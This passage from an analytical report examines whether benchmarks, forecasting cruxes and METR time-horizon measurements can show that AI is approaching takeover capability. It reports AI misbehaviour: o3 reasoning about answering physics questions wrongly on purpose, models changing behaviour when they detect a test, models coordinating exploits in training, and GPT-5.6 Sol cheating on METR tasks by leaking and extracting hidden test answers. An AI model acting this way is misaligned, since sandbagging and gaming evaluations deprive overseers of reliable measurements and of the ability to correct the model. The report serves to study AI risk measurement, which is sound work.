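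Whether the result holds for similar tasks depends partly on the number of attempts. If the attempts were independent, eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A hundred attempts would narrow that range, but they would all be on one network, which might have had an unusually weak password. To say anything about company networks in general, the institute would have to define the range of networks it cares about and draw a sample from it. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmark designers used any random sampling, while 12.3% took all their tasks from readily available data.

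Outside the laboratory, a hacking agent would face undocumented old machines, software that changes overnight, and staff who notice strange traffic. In programming, the gap between test results and real-world performance can be wide. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a well-known programming test. Medical schools can check the results of their simulated tests against how well students later treat patients in hospitals. Real break-ins can partly serve as that check for hacking tests.

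The claim that an agent would have power against opposition is the hardest to support. If the agent could take control of most company networks, it would gain files, computers and perhaps money, which in Bales's terms is power *to* do things. The company could still disconnect its machines, restore them from backups and call the police. To gain lasting power *over* people, the agent would have to do something people could not undo, or keep gaining faster than they could respond. The score provides no evidence about either, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as exercises against human opponents or studies of how long a hospital or a bank can manage without its computers.

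A failure at any of these points removes the support the test result was supposed to give, but it does not show that the agent is harmless. Someone who decides that the simulated network was too artificial should go back to what they believed before the test, and they may already have believed the agent was dangerous.

### Errors in both directions

Sceptics usually stress that tests overstate what AI systems can do, and the lack of opponents is one of several reasons to think so. Testers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, so the agent learns at once whether a command worked. They often supply accounts, passwords and a budget that a real intruder would have to obtain. Bengio and colleagues conclude that standardised benchmarks often overestimate how useful AI systems are in dynamic, real-world settings.

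According to Kirgis and colleagues, small obstacles such as pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) hold back web-browsing agents even as their other skills improve. This is somewhat reassuring, but once somebody removes such a bottleneck, performance in the world could jump without any warning in earlier test results.

Tests can also make a system look weaker than it is. Kirgis and colleagues, including the prominent sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor, document this error in detail. They re-examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with an airline's customers. Errors and ambiguities in the benchmark had understated performance by nearly 50% on a measure that requires an agent to succeed in all five of its attempts at a task. In other tests, mistakes in using tools sometimes accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often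 raised scores by over 10%. Hacking agents also keep improving as testers let them generate ten or a hundred times as much text, so a low score may reflect only the limit the tester set.

Models may also notice that they are in a test, which can distort the result in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, a model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experimental evidence that this awareness affects behaviour, from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it misbehaved covertly more often, and when they introduced the thought that it was in a test, it did so less.

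That experiment is about propensity. Test awareness distorts a measurement of ability only if the model has a reason to do badly, as sometimes happens. Kirgis and colleagues quote OpenAI's o3 reasoning that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would bring a penalty.

Researchers disagree about how common test awareness is. In the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, the evidence leaned against situational awareness, but more generous scoring would reverse that conclusion, and the models are now old. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers found that this newer model remarks that it is in a test about as often during ordinary use as during safety evaluations, except in tests where someone tries to trick it into breaking its rules. This comparison is a useful check on whether the tests are realistic, but it counts only suspicions that the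 model puts into words.

Better simulations may not solve the problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. A task that offered a chance to seize power would be especially likely to raise that suspicion.

Most tests also give one task to one agent, so they don't measure what the many copies Karnofsky describes could do together. Uuk and colleagues warn that testing each property in isolation can understate or overstate the risk, depending on how the properties combine. Models have already cooperated without being asked to. CSIS cites a timeline that says OpenAI models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

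Errors that make a test too easy weaken the evidence from a pass, and errors that hide ability weaken the evidence from a failure, so they do not simply cancel out. The table uses invented figures and assumes a reader who starts out 50% confident that a model has some real-world ability.

| Kind of test | Models with the ability that pass | Models without it that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
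|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks, strong elicitation | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Clean tasks, weak elicitation | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Realistic tasks with opponents, strong elicitation | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |

Many announced milestones probably resemble the clean test with strong elicitation, since developers want the best score they can get. Passing such a test should change people's minds only slightly about whether takeover is near, though sceptics can no longer cite a failure on that test.

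### Measuring the distance to harm

In a CSIS guide, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. He compares each harmful outcome to a gate at some height, and each actor's resources to the rungs of a ladder. A state might already have most of the rungs, such as money, experts and laboratories, while a novice has few. AI adds some rungs, and the test should measure how much closer they bring a particular actor to a particular outcome. Testers would therefore have to name the outcome and the actor, identify the bottleneck that the AI removes, and record what human help is still needed and which physical constraints remain. They should also ask whether the same ability helps defenders.

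In one biology study that CSIS describes, non-experts with access to a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps. Someone who saw only the protocol results would have thought AI helped much more than the laboratory trial suggests. The trial can't rule out some benefit from AI, and it is weak evidence about newer models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a randomised trial can show what caused a difference without showing that the result holds for other tasks or other versions of the AI.

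This scheme is hard to apply to takeover. A tester has to specify a path, and the threat models disagree about what the path is. Nobody knows where the threshold for success lies either, since that depends on how well people would resist. The scheme's great advantage is that it counts a model's access as well as its abilities. If companies let a model manage their servers, it moves closer to the threshold even if its test scores stay the same. If defenders use the same model to repair their software, the threshold rises, and the distance could grow even while scores improve. The objection that tests take place in controlled settings then becomes a list of things to measure, some of which researchers can observe without running a dangerous test.

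### What would make a milestone a better proxy

Adding opponents would be the most valuable change. In the network example, the institute could hire experienced defenders, let them change tactics during the exercise, and start the agent with no passwords and no money. The exercise should last for weeks, so that the agent has to recover from its mistakes and keep control after the defenders notice it. More realistic exercises need stronger containment, which limits how far this can go, since tests of this kind have already escaped into real systems.

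Testers could better estimate the most a model can do by reporting results at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the model can do better than the test shows. Testers should also have both single agents and teams of agents attempt the task. Publishing the logs would let outsiders see where the model took shortcuts, refused or got help from a person.

A record of successful predictions would also strengthen a milestone. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes predictive validity for AI agents as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. If the models that do best against the institute's defenders are later involved in the most serious real break-ins, the test will have a rough check against reality, similar to the one touch once provided for thermometers. The record would cover only part of what a takeover needs, and Uuk and colleagues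 note that people might never detect the worst incidents, but it would still be better than comparing one simulation with another.

Finally, both camps would have to accept the test before anyone runs it. Cronbach and Meehl held that someone who rejects the theory behind a test cannot accept its author's validation, so a sceptic could reasonably dismiss a result that alarms everyone else. The remedy is for people on each side to write down in advance how likely they think each outcome is. If their probabilities are almost the same, the milestone will not settle their disagreement, however realistic it is.

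## Forecasting studies: do milestones separate the two camps?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether milestones can settle the argument. It reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute project from the spring of 2023, in which eleven concerned and eleven sceptical forecasters estimated how likely various AI milestones were and how each milestone would change their minds about catastrophe.

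### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change one side's mind. It grew out of a 2022 tournament where the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the near future, and neither persuaded the other much.

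Critics blamed shallow discussion, so the follow-up was small and intensive. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, chosen with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks in April and May, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated in an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position.

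Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median concerned forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptical one rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well either, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

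An existential catastrophe in this sense is narrower than a takeover. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to scenarios in which AI takes control but people survive for some time. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the focus on extinction was possibly misleading, since extinction seemed perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The forecasts therefore relate milestones to only one possible result of a takeover, and are indirect evidence about takeover capability.

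### What an answer is worth

Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took each participant about ten minutes, and four that took about an hour. All but one of them concerned events up to 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each person's implied forecast of catastrophe if the answer was no.

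They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects learning the answer to change their belief. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%.

Alice can't simply average the two shifts, because they cancel out. A 35% chance of going up 8 points balances a 65% chance of going down 4.3 points. This is true of any consistent forecaster, since someone who expects an answer to raise their forecast on average should raise it now. The measure therefore counts the size of each shift regardless of its direction:

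Value of information = P(yes) × D(forecast if yes, forecast now) + P(no) × D(forecast if no, forecast now)

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The logarithms make a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count roughly 100 times as much as a move from 15% to 15.1%, which matters when half the participants have very low forecasts. With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.00797 if Alice learns that the answer to the crux is yes and 0.00266 if she learns that it is no. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so the crux provides about 2.1% of the most she could learn.

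Alice's question would have been among the most informative in the study. For the concerned group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended, would halve their own forecasts of catastrophe. It scored 2.4% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic. The most informative question for sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and it scored 1.15%. Both camps would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds, presumably because such people would have a good reason to.

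These figures use one question for a whole group. If each participant could choose their own best question, the median would still be only 5.3% of what there is to know for the concerned and 9.5% for the sceptics.

### Whether an answer brings people together

An answer could teach both camps a lot and leave them as far apart as before. Value of discrimination measures how much two people can expect their disagreement to shrink when they learn the answer:

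Value of discrimination = gap now − [P(yes) × gap if yes + P(no) × gap if no]

The gap between forecasts a and b is D(a, b) + D(b, a). The two forecasters may disagree about how likely a yes is, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should expect to converge, and a negative result means they should expect to move further apart.

Suppose Alice is 99% sure that human-level AI is coming and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if it arrives. If it doesn't, Alice still puts the chance at 60%, but Bob puts it at 0.4%. The gap between their forecasts is now 1.28. It would be zero if human-level AI arrived and about 1.53 if it didn't. Their compromise probability for its arrival is 50%, so the value of discrimination is about 0.52, or two fifths of their disagreement. This is a good crux because they agree on what human-level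 AI would mean for Bob's forecast but disagree about whether it will arrive.

No real question came close. The best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". It was the most useful crux for 33 of the 121 sceptic-concerned pairs, and a ten-minute version of the same question was the most useful for another 16.

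Even this crux would settle little between the pair in the middle of the ranking, who have the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found the three abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which would widen the gap between them. If METR did not find them, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%, which would narrow it. On average, the gap would narrow by about one percentage point, or 5.35% on the logarithmic scale.

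### Do both camps expect the milestones?

If both camps expect the same milestones, their arrival favours neither. We can check this objection one milestone at a time using the forecasts from 2023. The table gives group medians from Rosenberg and colleagues for questions that touch on all four families of milestone, and for a few others. The likelihood ratio is the concerned group's probability of a yes divided by the sceptics'.

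| Crux, by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned, sceptics | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Concerned forecast of catastrophe: if yes, if no | Sceptical forecast: if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds replication, resource acquisition and shutdown avoidance | 25%, 1% | 25 | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65%, 70% | 0.93 | 25%, 16% | 0.12%, 0.12% |
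| Half of the ten costliest cyberattacks rely on AI, and a breach kills or injures 100 people | 20%, 10% | 2 | 21%, 21% | 0.12%, 0.10% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2%, 0.3% | 6.7 | 20%, 20.9% | 1%, 0.10% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 6 | 30%, 17.8% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10%, 20% | 0.5 | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.10% |
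| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33%, 19% | 1.7 | 26%, 21% | 0.20%, 0.10% |

A METR finding would move someone undecided between the two camps to 96% confidence (odds of 25 to 1) that the concerned group had more accurately predicted what AI would be able to do by 2030. The coding milestone would leave them at 48%.

The objection is right about coding. Both camps thought an AI that writes long, faultless programs was more likely than not, and the sceptics were slightly more confident of it, so its arrival doesn't count against their view. Its failure to arrive would have had more effect, lowering the concerned camp's median forecast from 25% to 16%.

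The cyberattack event in the table would also have changed few minds, but for a different reason. Neither camp expected it, but neither thought it would be strong evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

The objection fails for the METR finding. The concerned group thought the finding 25 times as likely as the sceptics did, and it would have moved the median sceptic from about 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase in odds. Reaching the concerned group's 20% would take about a 250-fold increase, so sceptics would need between two and three independent findings of the same strength. After one such finding, the medians would be 25% and 1%, still 24 points apart.

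The value of discrimination is small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that alone would bring their average expected forecast above 0.1%. Sceptics must therefore expect to learn little from any question, even if a yes would change their forecast a lot. The 5% figure is also an average that people calculate before they know the answer, and it gives a yes little weight because sceptics thought a yes so unlikely. Once the answer is known to be yes, the likelihood ratio is a better guide to how much forecasts should change.

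The objection applies best to the study's largest milestone, AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

### What the medians hide

A group's median forecasts can be inconsistent with each other. One question was whether superforecasters would come to think it over 90% likely that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.75% if yes and 0.19% if no, but their overall median was about 0.1%. One person couldn't consistently give all three forecasts, because the overall forecast has to lie between the other two.

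The likelihood ratio of 25 for the METR finding has the same weakness. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, so their ratio is only about 2. For another pair, Flint and Riley, who gave it 1% and 55%, the ratio is 55. The camps' medians differ, but the question divides the camps less neatly than the medians suggest.

Many answers also differed between the short and long versions of the questions. The sceptics' median forecast after a yes on the METR question rose to 1% only in the version that took an hour. When they spent ten minutes on it, the median was 0.25%. For "escalating warning shots" (two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first), a yes raised the concerned group's median forecast to 37% in the short version but lowered it to 17% in the long one. Individual answers in the long version ranged from 6% to 90%.

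People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts during the project because politicians were paying attention.

### One "yes", different events

Part of the trouble is that participants pictured different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who thinks AI is dangerous will read "Will an AI resist being shut down?" and picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while someone who thinks AI is safe will picture a minor incident that only technically meets the wording. A sceptic called James reasoned this way about the METR crux. He said that an AI might only barely have the three abilities, that the question didn't require an AI to harm anyone, and that people would probably respond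 to a yes by strengthening their safeguards.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a yes could mean either a laboratory demonstration or an escape that took a government months to contain. Both camps agree that the demonstration would leave the odds of catastrophe unchanged and that the escape would multiply them by ten. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, and thinks there is a 5% chance that a yes would mean an escape, will say that a yes would raise the probability to 0.14%. A concerned person who starts at 20%, and puts the chance of an escape at 60%, will say 51%. They appear to disagree about what the milestone means, even though they would change their odds by the same factor after the same event.

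This slightly strengthens the case for milestones, because conditional forecasts may understate how much sceptics would change their views after a bad enough event, and more precise questions could reveal the larger change. But it also means that reporting that a crux "resolved yes" is much less informative than describing what the AI did.

Other disagreements would remain even with a precise description. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% in the sceptical group, so the outcome should separate the camps very well. But ten participants said that such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said that it would lower the risk, and four said neither. Some thought that AI productive enough to cause a boom would also be dangerous, while others thought that a boom would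 show people had learned to control it. The METR finding divided the concerned group in a similar way. Some took it to mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it showed that testers were catching the danger in time.

### Which cruxes have been met

Most of the questions run until 2030, but AI appears to have already met one milestone that few people expected it to meet. The mathematics crux was whether an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, any Millennium Prize problem, or any unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

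By the medians in the table, this should have left the concerned group at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, the same as at the end of the project. Judging by their own forecasts, the participants saw this major achievement in AI as almost no evidence about catastrophe.

AI has nearly met the forecasting crux, which requires it to beat the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench, the test that TakeOverBench uses for political strategy (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). The stated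 conditional probabilities imply a somewhat larger change for this crux, to 26% for the concerned and 0.20% for the sceptics.

The institute could in principle ask these AI forecasters about its old cruxes, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still need to test. The human participants' conditional forecasts have no track record either, and nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 for many decades.

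Another crux was whether one of the four leading AI companies would be in a country that isn't a democracy. The concerned gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. It is arguably close to happening. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October a model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored second on an index of leading models. However, a panel of experts decides the question, which is about the ranking of companies, not single models. A yes would put the concerned median at 23.8% and the sceptical median at 0.18%, so it would hardly affect the argument.

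The power-seeking crux is partly met, because the break-in at Hugging Face appears to count as hacking by an AI acting autonomously, one of the behaviours the question lists. The question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system afterwards. If both conditions were met, the median forecast in the concerned group would be 30%, compared with 17.8% if they weren't, while the sceptics' forecast would rise only to 0.20%. The METR crux is harder to satisfy, because an evaluator would have to find all three abilities under realistic conditions, and a replication test covers only one.

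No crux has definitely failed yet, because the deadlines are years away. The most likely to fail is the one that requires US economic growth to average 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, since Todd finds no large effect of AI on GDP so far. Failure would not change either camp's median forecast, because each camp gave the same median whether the answer was yes or no.

These results can't be added together into one large update, because Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to several cruxes at once, and many of the cruxes depend on the same general progress in AI.

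### Surprise about speed and surprise about danger

In later forecasts, most people expected AI to advance more slowly than it has. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including his own and those of LEAP, a panel made up of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies generally overestimated it, though slightly.

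| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI agents complete 80% of the time | 3 hours, by most panellists | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32%, by Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23%, by Todd, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
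| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion, by superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace described in their own scenario, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July 2026. Progress has therefore been faster than the typical panellist expected but slower than in the best-known aggressive scenario. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

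All of these surprises are about speed, and they concern test scores, money and the economy. Whether they are also evidence of danger depends on why a person thought the danger was low. Some of the 2023 sceptics thought sufficiently powerful AI would come too late to cause extinction by 2100. Others stressed that killing everyone is very hard, that nobody had shown why an AI would want to, or that people would react to early harm.

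Fast progress undermines only the sceptics' argument that dangerous AI is far off. James said he would think very differently about the risk in the 22nd century or later, so a sceptic like him should be more worried when AI milestones arrive decades earlier than expected. Gus, another sceptic, distrusted reasoning from thought experiments altogether, so rapid progress in mathematics gives him no new reason to believe that AI systems will turn against people.

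The longer-term forecasts suggest that timing matters more than the sceptics' answers about particular milestones imply. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group gave these a 40% chance over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave them 30%. The concerned group put most of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics gave 7.6% to the years before 2100, 12% to the following century and 20% to the centuries after that. The study's closest question to one about takeover was when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

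If sceptics think the risk comes with very powerful AI, and such AI arrives much earlier than they expected, they should move some of the risk they assigned to later centuries into this one. Their stated reactions to the coding and mathematics cruxes include little of this shift. Either they had already expected those particular advances, or they underestimated how much a general acceleration would change their forecasts, and the study doesn't show which.

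The surprises about speed are weaker evidence for trusting the concerned camp's judgement in general. The superforecasters Todd scored are not the same group as the nine sceptics of 2023, and predicting test scores two years ahead is a different task from predicting catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics also gave a higher chance than the concerned group (20% against 10%) to the mathematics crux, which AI appears to have met.

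## Tests of autonomous work: time horizons

One measure that forecasters underestimated was the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, which METR calls an agent's time horizon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a Google DeepMind engineer described the measure as many people's introduction to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. METR has also used it to argue about takeover risk, naming a time horizon below which it thought the risk was very low. AI agents have since passed that level.

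### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined an AI model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's blog post of the same title (2025), the researchers explained that they chose task length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

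METR starts with tasks that take from a few seconds to days, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR then hires professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked usable human times for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

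Next come the agents. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers combine the model with a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and run it six times on every task. They look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them. They then fit a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

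log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which both sides equal zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the odds of success are four to one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.57. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. On this curve, the model has a 36% chance of completing a task of 5 hours 24 minutes and, if the curve holds for much longer tasks, about a 10% chance at 40 hours. Because success declines gradually with task length, agents sometimes complete tasks well beyond their horizon.

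### What a 40-hour horizon does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often take it to be how long the agent can run unattended. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 40 hours. It may finish in a fraction of that time, because agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent could run for a month on simple work and still have a short horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them at the same time.

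METR's tasks are self-contained, so the people it times for comparison know nothing about the project beyond the instructions. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project well might need much less time.

A 50% horizon also does not mean that the agent has an even chance at each task of that length. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

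### The 20-hour and 40-hour levels

In November 2025, METR concluded that OpenAI's agents posed a very low risk of takeover for the next six months. This conclusion relied on a projection of the agents' time horizons. METR used its past data to simulate many plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models, and allowed for the possibility that the company had equally capable models in-house before it released them. It then took a figure near the top of the simulated range, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and thought that most other projection methods would give less than 20 hours.

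METR judged that even an agent with a 20-hour time horizon would be too unreliable for either of its two precursors to takeover, which are speeding up AI research tenfold and replicating against human resistance. The agent would still fail at least half the time at jobs such as rebuilding a Flash video game from playing it, or writing a text adventure from a specification. METR expected the agent's 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than a fifth of the time at many day-long tasks.

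The 40-hour level has less support. The reader whose objection led TakeOverBench to adopt it cited METR's report on GPT-5. The reader first called 40 hours a working lower bound, then an initial guess at a warning threshold for the same two precursors. The reader didn't know METR's exact reasoning, but suggested that people can't really start a viable company with a plan that takes only a week's work. An AI system that could do so at the 40-hour level, while constantly evading detection, would need advantages people lack to make up for its weaknesses.

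The 20-hour and 40-hour levels are experienced testers' judgements about how much ability would be enough, not results of experiments linking task length to replication or research speed. METR considered the 20-hour level safe, so exceeding it removes a reason to think a model is safe but doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The 40-hour level was a signal to investigate further.

### How horizons passed both levels

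Horizons grew quickly after that. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she had withdrawn that guess as too low because METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

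| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | – |
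| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as success | over 270 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | – |

Mythos exceeded METR's projected upper bound on time horizons, 13 hours 25 minutes, within weeks of the projected date. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, so this doesn't refute it, but the bound did not hold for the industry as a whole.

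When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic scaffold, and its measured time horizon depended heavily on how the cheating was scored. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Scoring it as success gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven work weeks (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). Discarding those attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

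For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had moved the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. For Sol, the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four doublings, or over a year of progress at recent rates.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. This was probably the best available inference, but it is a weak safeguard against surprises, because the measurement was supposed to detect a model that broke the trend.

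It is also unclear which way of scoring Sol better measures takeover capability. A system trying to seize power would not keep to the rules, and finding a flaw in a test takes some of the skill needed to find one in a bank's software, so the low figure may leave out some real ability to get around obstacles. But the high figure counts a task as completed when the model extracted the answer, which doesn't show that it can do the week of work the task was meant to require.

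METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, so AI agents have roughly reached the warning level.

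### Few long tasks

Critics of the method focus on how few long tasks it uses. METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest. The newest models' results therefore depended on a few dozen tasks of uncertain length.

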